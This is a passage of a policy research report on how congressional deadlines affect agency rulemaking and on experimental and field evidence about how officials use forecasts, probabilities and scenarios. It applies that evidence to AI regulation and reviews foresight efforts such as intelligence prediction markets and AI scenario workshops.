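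Comparisons of rules with and without deadlines are hard to interpret because Congress doesn't set deadlines at random. It tends to set them for more important rules, which take longer, so a simple comparison of averages probably understates how much deadlines speed up rulemaking. *A Race for the Regs*, which uses laws passed from 1995 to 2014, shows that Congress is also more likely to impose deadlines under unified government, when one party controls both houses and the presidency. At such times the agency's leaders often want the rule as much as Congress does, and have reason to finish it before the party loses its majority. Some of the speed that researchers credit to deadlines may therefore come from this agreement.

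Federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines between 1995 and 2014, more than half of the deadlines Congress had set, according to the R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines*. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites a report by Congress's audit office that the EPA was late with 256 of 338 actions required under the Clean Air Act. Wu also writes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required more than 400 rules within a year. By May 2023, almost thirteen years after the act passed, agencies had written 224 of them. Critics blamed the agencies, while the agencies and some legislators said the deadlines had been too short.

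Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat lateness as a management problem. They examined every rule with a statutory deadline that appeared in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2012. In their account, managers try to get the most out of the whole agenda within two limits, the political feasibility of each rule and the agency's capacity to write it. A forecast might make a rule more politically feasible by making it easier to defend to Congress or the White House, but it would not increase the agency's capacity, which may be limited by how few of its staff understand AI.

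Someone harmed by an agency's missed deadline can sue, and it is much easier to win if the law sets a specific date than if the agency only has a general duty to act within a reasonable time. The court usually sets a new date but, as Wu explains, it cannot dictate what the rule must contain if the law leaves that to the agency. Forecasters who sue over a missed deadline could therefore win an order for a rule and still get one that ignores their forecast.

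Congress sometimes writes the penalty for missing a deadline into the statute, which lawyers call a hammer provision. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the EPA failed to issue rules on them in time. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) proposed rules would become final if the agency did not finish its rules within 24 months. Under a provision like the second, a forecast that arrives during public comment may be too late, because the agency can let its proposal take effect.

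### What agencies give up to meet a date

Gersen and O'Connell point out that when resources are limited, deadlines move them from work without a deadline to work with one. A deadline does not by itself bring more staff, so if an agency has twelve rule writers and Congress sets deadlines for two rules that need five people each, only two people are left to cover all other subjects. A forecast about one of the required rules reaches five people who have to decide something by a known date, while only the other two have time for forecasts about anything else.

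Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews research on this crowding out. Eric Biber made a theoretical argument that an order to act makes an agency spend money and labour on a subject it had not budgeted for, possibly at the expense of more important ones. Daniel Carpenter and Justin Grimmer looked for the effect in FDA drug reviews. In Porat's summary, the FDA reviewed drugs faster under deadlines because it spent less time on analysis, and it delayed other work to compensate for the effort. This evidence comes from one agency with an unusual workload. Nobody seems to have counted the rules that agencies never began because they had moved staff to meet a deadline on something else. Such rules would be hard to count, since an idea that staff drop early may never appear in the Unified Agenda.

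Agencies can also save time by consulting less. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines were more likely to be interim final rules, which an agency issues without first publishing a proposal for comment. The agency normally needs "good cause" to do this, meaning that prior consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of major interim final rules published between January 2013 and January 2025. GAO gives natural disasters and public health emergencies as examples of good cause, so the figure does not show how often a deadline was the reason.

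An agency might cite a forecast of imminent harm as a reason to skip consultation. This would be a weaker reason than a disaster that has already happened, and the agency would lose comments that might have exposed mistakes in the forecast. More often, skipping consultation would disadvantage forecasters, because an interim final rule removes their chance to submit evidence before the agency settles the text.

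Porat cites work by Patrick McLaughlin and Jerry Ellig, who found that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also spent less time reviewing rules with deadlines. Art Fraas, who worked there for decades, recalled that under court deadlines reviewers could look only at the main issues. They would then probably give little attention to a probability deep in a cost-benefit analysis, whether or not it was sound.

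It is less certain whether less time makes the analysis worse. Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall scored about a decade of the EPA's regulatory analyses and found that the better ones had more time at the agency and in White House review. A study published by the Mercatus Center scored regulations from 2008 and found that "midnight" rules, which an outgoing administration hurries to finish, scored about 19 percent below the mean. In the same study, longer White House review predicted better analysis, but not after the researchers accounted for rules that simply set out how an agency spends or collects money. Such rules get short reviews and poor analysis, so part of the link between time and quality reflects the kind of rule.

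An agency that adopts a forecast under a deadline will usually have to defend it in court as thoroughly as if it had taken longer. Gersen and O'Connell reported that many courts excuse agencies for skipping procedures under a deadline, and that some also review the substance of the decision less closely. Wu looked for this second kind of leniency in federal appeals decisions up to March 2024 and found signs of it in only two of 103. Wu proposes that Congress relax judicial review for agencies that meet their deadlines. This would help an agency act on a rough forecast of a fast-moving risk, but Wu accepts that it could also lead to worse decisions.

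### Decisions made just before the deadline

It is usually hard to tell whether a rushed rule was a bad one. Drug approvals are easier to judge because doctors and patients report what happens afterwards. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff. In return, it gave the agency deadlines for reviewing new drugs, after two decades without any. The limit became six months for the most urgently needed drugs and, from 1997, ten months for most others.

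Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, combined records of when drugs were approved and what later happened to them. If deadlines matter, approvals should bunch just before the limit, but not at the same point in reviews from before the limit existed. They found this bunching. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of advisory committee meetings suggested that this was because staff had less time at the end to work out warning labels and plans for managing risks.

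Carpenter's earlier work on the same question, in a revised version, found that 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*. This threefold difference rests on roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors in the data could change it noticeably. Carpenter had issued the revision because the original contained errors.

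Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the 2012 result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and including those variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Confounding is a reasonable worry because a drug with ambiguous trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to have safety problems later, even if nobody rushes the review.

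Later work partly avoids this problem by looking at dates unrelated to the drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examines approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 percent of them, more than twice its share of the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. According to the working paper, drugs approved at these times had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. There is less reason to expect inherently riskier drugs to come up for decision in December, though companies may time their applications in ways that affect the comparison.

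Officials probably bunch decisions before a deadline, but it is somewhat less certain that the decisions suffer. Applying this to rulemaking requires a further inference, because the FDA makes the same kind of decision many times, while a rule on a new technology may have no precedent at the agency. If anything, the lack of precedent probably leaves less time to consider new evidence. Officials finishing a rule in the last month before a deadline are unlikely to reopen its scope because of a forecast published that week.

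### Reviews at fixed intervals

Once an agency issues a required rule, its staff move to the next one. A scheduled review gives them a reason to return to the earlier rule. The usual example is the U.S. Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to review its limits for common air pollutants every five years with the help of an independent scientific committee, and to set them at a level that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety.

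The EPA set its first annual limit for fine particles in 1997, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It kept that limit in 2006, lowered it to 12 in 2012, kept it again in 2020, and lowered it to 9 in 2024 after reconsidering its 2020 decision. The reviews came late, but researchers knew that the EPA would eventually have to consider new studies, and they knew which studies would count. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits, so the agency may not use even an excellent forecast of compliance costs.

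In 1988 Congress gave the EPA ten years to re-examine the approvals of 700 pesticide substances. Congress later added more deadlines and provided fees to pay for the work, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Lawmakers have written shorter review cycles for AI, such as California's annual review of the definitions in its frontier AI law. With a shorter cycle, a forecast has less time to go out of date before officials can use it, but staff have to do the reviews more often.

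### When a forecast arrives

Suppose Congress passes a law on January 1, 2027 that gives an agency two years to issue a significant rule on AI, much as it gave the Federal Aviation Administration deadlines for drones in 2012. If the agency misses the deadline by the average delay in Gersen and O'Connell's study, it will finish in late May 2030. If it also takes the average time from proposal to completion for a significant rule with a deadline, it will publish the proposal in late January 2029, about three weeks after the final rule was due. These dates are only a rough guide because the two averages come from different samples and individual rules vary a great deal.

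A forecast is most likely to affect the rule in 2027 and 2028, when the agency has assigned staff but they have not yet fixed the definitions, thresholds or compliance dates. By the time the proposal is published, the agency will have written down most of these choices and justified them legally. Forecasters who wait until then could still affect a threshold through their comments. But if a change needs a supplemental proposal, managers who are already late have a strong reason to leave it for a future rule.

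If the forecast comes out in the summer of 2030, the agency has no duty to consider it unless someone files a petition or the law provides for a review. The rule writers have probably moved on to the next rule due. A court can do little either, because the agency has already done what Congress ordered.

Early forecasts, by contrast, can be out of date by the time the agency finishes its rule. One published in 2027 would be three years old by then, and AI researchers' median dates have moved by more than a decade between surveys a year apart. If the agency updates the numbers after comments close, it invites the objection that the EPA's climate modelling now faces. It could avoid this by using the proposal to request updated forecasts and explain how a change in them would alter the rule.

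## Experiments on how officials respond to forecasts and stories

A forecast that reaches an agency in time must still persuade someone there. Researchers have run controlled experiments on legislators, mayors, military officers and aid officials to learn what gets their attention and what changes their minds. Most of these people had more freedom to act on what they learned than staff who write rules under a statute.

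### Getting officials to look

The most relevant experiment concerned AI policy but did not test forecasts. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Engagement was measured by link clicks and by webinar sign-ups and attendance. Compared with the control group, it was 28 percent higher for expert information and 34 percent higher for stories. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Stressing economic competition rather than ethics made no difference to engagement.

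Clicks and sign-ups measure attention, not whether a legislator changed a view or a bill. Schiff and Schiff also report that legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed AI laws, and in legislatures with more staff and resources. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when AI policy still looked bipartisan, and might get a different response today. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how partisan conflict enters such a field.

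Stories have helped on other subjects too. Researchers at Penn State ran five randomized trials, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails, on legislators who had taken an interest in substance use. The trials compared fact sheets with and without a personal story, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*.

Attention can also spread from one official to another. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about an experiment in a southern state legislature in which he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills and randomly varied which bills each one learned about. Legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so a briefing can influence legislators who didn't receive it. The same may happen in an agency where two or three AI specialists advise everyone else.

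### From a briefing to a changed policy

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured whether research changed what governments did. At a convention for Brazilian mayors, they invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors, the control group, received no invitation. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by about 10 percentage points.

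The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised adoption by roughly 4 points. An organisation that plans to brief regulators should probably expect an effect closer to 4 points, since it can't make them attend.

Reminder letters are also close to a best case for getting officials to act on research. They are cheap and uncontroversial, they address a problem mayors already wanted to solve, and a mayor can order them directly. The instructor also showed an example letter. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. Forecasts of AI risk seldom come with such a ready remedy, and a regulator cannot simply order one.

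### How far officials revise their estimates

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, showed them the result of a real study, and asked again. On average, the officials moved their estimates a little over a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but less than statistical theory recommends. They should have given a large Colombian study about 11 times as much relative weight as a small Jamaican one, but they gave it less than twice as much.

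The usual standard for such revisions is Bayesian updating, in which people weight new information by its precision. If the errors in both estimates are normally distributed, an official should move a fraction *k* of the way towards a new estimate:

*k* = *v*₀² / (*v*₀² + *v*₁²)

Here *v*₀ is the standard deviation of the official's own estimate and *v*₁ is that of the new estimate. Suppose an official expects AI to match human experts in 2050, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and then reads a forecast of 2035. If the forecast is equally uncertain, *k* is one half and the official should move the estimate to the middle of 2042. If the forecast's standard deviation is 20 years, *k* is one fifth and the official should move the estimate only to 2047.

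Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that people pay too little attention to the width of confidence intervals when they update their beliefs. They recruited 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mostly through workshops and the headquarters of two development banks. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, then saw hypothetical study results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals. After seeing the results, they gave 95 percent ranges that were 31 percent narrower than Bayesian updating would have produced. Policymakers, who made up about a fifth of the sample, began with more confident expectations than the researchers despite knowing the programmes less well.

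This is a bad sign for AI forecasts because their ranges are so wide. The official in the example would probably move too far on the vaguer forecast. Vivalt and Coville got better results when they gave people sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, but doing that with AI forecasts could backfire. Surveying thousands of AI researchers gives a precise measure of their median opinion, but the large sample does little to make that opinion accurate about AI.

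Their participants also revised more after good news than bad, while Hjort and colleagues found no such pattern among the Brazilian officials. It is hard to say which result would matter for a regulator, because a low-risk forecast is good news for the public but a high-risk forecast makes the agency's work look more important.

Officials also care about where advice comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes to raise school enrolment. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, which is more than most programmes achieve. Nakajima (2021) studied the staff of American state and local education agencies, who are closer to rule writers. They preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but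 had no preference for experiments over observational studies. An agency's staff may therefore trust a colleague's opinion about AI more than a better forecast from an unfamiliar group.

### Probabilities in numbers and in words

Many intelligence agencies avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, and rated on seven-point scales how willing they were to go ahead and how willing they were to wait for more information. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, while others read that there was a 65 percent chance.

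Numerical probabilities did not make officials rash, and they may have made them more cautious in certain cases. In a group of 199 officials, numbers lowered average support for a rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. In the main group of 208, who read about a rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces, numbers lowered average support by only 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 199 officials saw only the rescue with a 65 percent chance, and numbers lowered the main group's support for that version by a similar 0.92 points.

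Readers may take "likely" to mean more than 65 percent. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understand official vocabularies of probability, including the UN climate panel's, less well than vocabularies based on evidence of how people interpret the words.

In the experiment, the risky choice was to launch an operation. For a regulator, it is unclear which choice is the cautious one. A regulator who hears that there is a 10 percent chance of disaster could impose a rule as a precaution or wait for better evidence. If numerical forecasts mainly make people want more information, they may lead an agency to open an inquiry early on, but also to delay a rule that is nearly finished.

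The officials did worse when they had to produce probabilities themselves. They tended to be too certain, and using numbers made them more so, especially the least accurate officials. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later collected more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 security officials from over forty countries. Statements to which they gave a 90 percent chance were true only about 57 percent of the time. Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials without the training (lower is better). Both groups were less accurate on average than someone who answered 50 percent to every question, which scores 0.250.

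These were quick survey answers, and an agency's economists would take longer. But rule writers also have to make their own forecasts, usually of how much a rule would reduce a risk, and overconfidence could do the most damage in those forecasts.

### Scenarios as an alternative

Scenarios might avoid some of these problems, since they don't require anyone to believe a number. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. One group used software that presented the uncertainty as forecasts, and the other group's software presented it as scenarios. Columbia University's project description, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, describes the contrast as between best-estimate probabilities and alternative scenarios. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose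 strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures significantly more often. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

Earlier researchers had hoped that scenarios would also reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker suggested in 1993 that scenarios use one bias to counter another. A detailed story seems more probable than it should, which can make people take seriously a future they had dismissed. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) recount in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that Schoemaker's business students widened the ranges of their estimates after using scenarios. But in 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group.

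Phadnis and colleagues then tested scenarios on working experts from firms and government at three American transport agencies, without a control group. Average confidence at one workshop barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. At another, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65 to 50 percent. Only 27 people made those 351 recommendations, so the result is less certain than if each had come from a different person.

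The experts first worked with a single scenario, and their opinions tended to follow it. When they changed their minds about a project, 63 percent of the changes were in favour if the project suited their scenario, and 69 percent were against if it was wasteful in that scenario. Reading one vivid account of the future, such as *AI 2027*, may steer staff in the same way, which is a reason to give them several accounts.

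Flexible and robust choices suit a regulator with wide discretion, who could phase in duties or schedule a review. But under a "significant risk" statute like the one in *Benzene*, focusing on worst cases could lead staff to choose a sensible measure that they cannot legally justify.

### Would rule writers respond in the same way?

Career officials probably share the biases found in these experiments. Vivalt and Coville saw no significant difference in bias among policymakers, aid staff and researchers, and Friedman found overconfidence in all nineteen groups he surveyed. But Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) describes an Ethiopian experiment in which officials held significantly fewer mistaken beliefs when they had an incentive to gather evidence first. The need to defend a rule in court may give American officials a similar incentive.

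It is much less certain that a changed belief would change a rule. Slides from the World Bank (2025) list three requirements for evidence-based policy: evidence, the ability to interpret it, and the willingness and capacity to act on it. Most of the experiments concern interpretation. The Brazilian mayors also had the capacity to act, because they had the authority to send tax reminders. A rule writer may lack that capacity, however persuasive the forecast is. Colleagues, lawyers and White House reviewers will all examine the draft rule before it becomes binding, and their scrutiny could correct an individual's overreaction to a forecast or remove the forecast's influence altogether.

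There seems to be no published experiment that gave AI forecasts to staff who write rules under a statute, although a very recent one may exist. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, the nonprofit CivAI has given demonstrations of AI risks to staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and to state lawmakers. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether such demonstrations change what officials do.

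### The missing experiment

Researchers could recruit rule writers, economists and lawyers from several agencies and give each the same fictional file: technical evidence, a statutory deadline and a draft rule on how AI developers must report dangerous failures. Each participant would also receive one of four documents, chosen at random and equal in length:

- general background on AI;
- a numerical forecast of harm, with its range and reasoning;
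- a scenario that describes the same harm without probabilities;
- a conditional forecast that compares the risk with and without the rule.

The researchers would separately assign each participant, at random, one of the three kinds of statute in the earlier example: one with the phrase "may endanger", one with "significant risk" or one that doesn't mention AI. Participants would estimate the risk before and after reading their document. They would then either set the rule's scope, reporting deadline and start date or decline to issue it, and would justify their decision in writing. Administrative lawyers who did not know which document a participant had read would judge whether a court could uphold the justification.

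If staff take both the forecast and the law seriously, the forecast should affect the rule under the "may endanger" and "significant risk" statutes. Under the statute that does not mention AI, they should decline to issue the rule whatever they have read. If they become more willing to regulate under that statute after reading the forecast, it is leading them to exceed their mandate. If their risk estimates change but the rule stays the same under every statute, something other than disbelief is holding them back. Under the "significant risk" statute, the conditional forecast should produce better justifications than the plain one because it addresses what the agency has to show.

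The main difficulty is finding enough participants. Suppose 30 percent of staff who read the general background tighten the reporting deadline, compared with 40 percent of those who read a forecast. That difference is about as large as the effect on mayors who attended the Brazilian session. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 356 people in each group. Testing four documents under three statutes would require 12 groups, or almost 4,300 participants. Researchers would need fewer people if each person worked through several files, or if they began with two documents and two statutes.

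An agency could also test how forecasts affect real rules by randomly choosing which planned rulemakings receive one at the start. It would have to wait years for the final texts, and few agencies plan enough rules on AI to make the comparison worthwhile.

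## Evaluations of foresight in government

Governments have commissioned scenarios and forecasts for decades, so researchers can also study what officials did with them in their ordinary work. *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), which RAND researchers wrote for the European Environment Agency, reviews 52 studies of how organisations use scenarios and with what results. It reports "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that supporters often claim.

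### Scenarios that almost everyone uses

Only one of the 52 studies measured whether scenarios improve an organisation's results. In two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, firms that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. This is only a correlation, and profitable firms may have more money for planning. Supporters argue that scenarios lead organisations to strategies that hold up in many futures. People in the fishery experiment chose such strategies, but the RAND researchers found no study that later checked whether organisations that used scenarios had coped better. The evidence that people learn from scenarios is somewhat stronger. In a series of workshops, managers at a Californian water agency came to understand the problems of climate change better, and their views on how to respond shifted.

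The researchers warn that managers may reject a scenario if it describes a threat they can do nothing about. They cite a 2002 study of a top management team, which is weak evidence about public bodies. If government officials do react this way, the problem is probably worse for regulators, because a statute can rule out a response that would be technically easy.

Scenario planners in a company usually know who their client is. In government, several departments may share a problem but have legitimate, conflicting aims, so it can be hard to find a single client. At the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, one project contained three contradictory interpretations of its scenario axes, the two main uncertainties that distinguish the scenarios. The staff never settled on one, and their publications treated the axes in different ways. A regulator with one rule to write is an easier client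 because it has a known team and often a deadline. But a scenario about advanced AI may cover cyberattacks, unemployment and war, and no regulator has a mandate that broad.

Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro, who oversaw the review at the agency, also wrote about scenarios in public policy in 2009. According to the summary of their work in *A critical analysis on the use of scenario planning* (Georgiou and Pantos, 2022), scenarios let policymakers rehearse strategies and test how acceptable they would be, provided the participants are diverse and aware of their own biases. Da Costa and colleagues held workshops where practitioners and policymakers reviewed the impact of foresight together. They describe several functions foresight can have, including informing policy, helping officials carry it out and serving a symbolic purpose, but found that in practice it had limited relevance to policy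 decisions.

Dutch officials use scenarios more than most. PBL, the national environmental assessment agency, has a statutory duty to publish studies of the future. Its guide for officials, *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and de Wit, 2019), summarises several surveys of how officials use scenarios. In one, a 2008 survey of staff at government departments and related research institutes, nearly all respondents knew about scenarios and more than 90 percent used them.

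The same guide shows that such a figure provides little information. Officials often took one scenario from a set and treated it as a forecast. The housing ministry based its agreements about new urban development on a single scenario or projection. The long-term plan for the Randstad, the urban west of the country, covered only the two scenarios with high economic growth. When the economy collapsed in 2008, it was unclear which of the planned investments would still be worthwhile. Most cost-benefit analyses of motorway extensions also presented just one scenario, even when analysts had calculated several. The analysts tended to choose the scenario with the highest traffic growth and describe it as the middle estimate.

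Dammers and colleagues give several reasons for this. Officials find it hard to base a policy on several futures at once, and people who negotiate with many organisations want one simple picture. The leader of the Randstad project saw high growth as a goal, and low-growth scenarios might have undermined the optimism the project depended on. Analysts were sometimes pressured to pick scenarios that made a road look more worthwhile, which is close to symbolic use.

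Because PBL makes many of these scenarios, it judges officials' use of them by what the developers intended, but an official may have good reasons to use a scenario differently. The motorway analyses are harder to defend, because an analysis that counts only the benefits under high traffic growth doesn't show decisionmakers how the road would perform if traffic grew slowly.

### Accurate forecasts that analysts ignored

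Numerical forecasts can be checked, unlike scenarios, but even accurate ones have fared no better. For ten years from 2010, the US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, in which staff traded points on world events. If a contract worth one point in the event of a North Korean nuclear test trades at 0.60, the implied chance of a test is about 60 percent. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports.

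Hardly anyone used the prediction market's forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) quotes one insider's estimate that 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market over its lifetime, or one report for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. A second programme, which ran from 2010 to 2015, asked people for probabilities directly and gave more weight to forecasters with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but none of the paper's interviewees knew of any attempt to include them in a finished report.

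The market had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it over for a time and then returned it to IARPA, the research agency that had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate to develop new methods, and funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the two programmes, and sorted their answers under five possible obstacles:

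| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decisionmakers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Too little awareness that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Bureaucratic politics mostly meant that using the forecasts could hurt analysts and would not benefit them. Rank carried no weight in the market, and a record of numerical forecasts would show which analysts had been wrong. Explaining the lack of interest, one interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. One analyst had ignored the forecasts because he thought the people making them were bored and had no actual job.

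These percentages measure opinion somewhat indirectly. The interviewers asked how to make new forecasting programmes last, and counted an answer towards an obstacle if any of the three researchers thought the two were related. The results therefore show what insiders would fix, which may differ from what caused the failure. The account of how the market lost its owner is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's view of colleagues' motives.

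Intelligence analysts could ignore the prediction market without telling anyone, but regulators have to answer the major criticisms in public comments. This requirement gives them a reason to read any forecasts in those comments, even if it doesn't make them interested in probabilities.

Britain started a similar programme in April 2020. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (The Economist, 2021) describes Cosmic Bazaar, a website where civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies make forecasts, which the government created to improve its intelligence analysis. It reports that 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several other bodies made more than 10,000 forecasts in about a year. The programme had about 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that works with it. The British government was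 still interested in crowd forecasting in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a software supplier.

Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Cosmic Bazaar a success and says that earlier American efforts failed for bureaucratic reasons. Cosmic Bazaar has had a more stable home, since the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment runs it. But the published figures cover only the numbers of forecasters and forecasts, and the American market also did well on both. They don't show how often British assessments cite the forecasts, or whether any minister decided differently because of one. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council announced another pilot in 2022. In December 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' memo *Collaborative Intelligence* was still urging American intelligence to adopt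 the method.

### Recent work on AI

Recent studies of foresight and AI policy focus more on what governments and experts want than on what foresight has changed. The OECD published a framework for governing emerging technologies in 2024. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the view that governments still use foresight only piecemeal in technology policy. The framework consists mainly of advice on how to use foresight more.

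In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) looked for foresight methods in national AI strategies. They found expert panels in 80 percent of the strategies, horizon scanning in 65 percent and scenarios in 55 percent, including methods that a strategy only implied. They recommend that governments connect foresight more closely to the measures they adopt, but they only measured what the documents contain. They give their sample as "15-20" strategies and list 20, all dated between 2017 and 2021, so the results describe policy before ChatGPT.

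In their review of earlier research, Azin and Zandhessami mention a study in which foresight significantly influenced research priorities in several European countries but had a limited effect on regulation. They give no details of the study, so it deserves little weight on its own. The result is plausible, though, because research funders can usually move money at their own discretion, while a regulator needs legal grounds for a new rule.

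Ojanen and colleagues ran a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps where experts disagree. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds in 2024. The panel rated ways to keep the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, up to date as the technology changes. It rated having enough resources for enforcement highest, with 84 percent calling this important, while 78 percent said the same of updating the law through delegated acts and similar measures. It rated regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, lowest.

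Ojanen and colleagues argue from this that a law stays relevant mainly through political commitment and the money to enforce it. The survey is evidence only of the opinions of a small panel with very few members from industry. It was also taken while officials were still working out how to implement the Act, and no panel member reported a forecast's effect on a rule. Some wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, to have a mandate for foresight and horizon scanning. If they are right, an agency without such a mandate may neglect forecasts for the same reason IARPA gave up its prediction market.

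Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, tried out AI scenarios at a one-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. It held the workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed five scenarios for 2030, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI advances but remains mostly under its users' control, while society becomes more vulnerable. In the other three, superintelligence belongs to several rivals, to a single power or to nobody.

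According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, the workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including human-level or superhuman AI within five years. This is a recommendation, and the workshop's design made it likely, because the organisers chose the scenarios to bring out neglected risks and described them in a paper that participants received beforehand. A summary of one day's discussion cannot show whether any official later made a different decision.

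The workshop reached the public debate through an August 2026 article from the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network. The article cited the workshop as having concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years, but left out the scenario in which progress stalls. Dutch officials similarly kept only part of a set of scenarios. The citation is evidence that the workshop drew attention, but not that it affected any policy measure.

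### Possibility in place of probability

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) object to how security officials use fictional scenarios about AI. Such scenarios describe what could happen and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson accept that thinking in probabilities also has faults. People round small probabilities down to zero, and before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies failed to act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they thought the plot highly unlikely.

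Leaving probabilities out of scenarios does not remove people's biases. Readers still focus on one scenario, and fear makes them treat a possible event as a probable one. Detail also makes a story more convincing, although every added event makes it less likely. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that criminals use AI to black out a city and, if they do, a 50 percent chance that the blackout spreads abroad. The chance of both events is 15 percent, but the full story may seem more believable than the first event alone.

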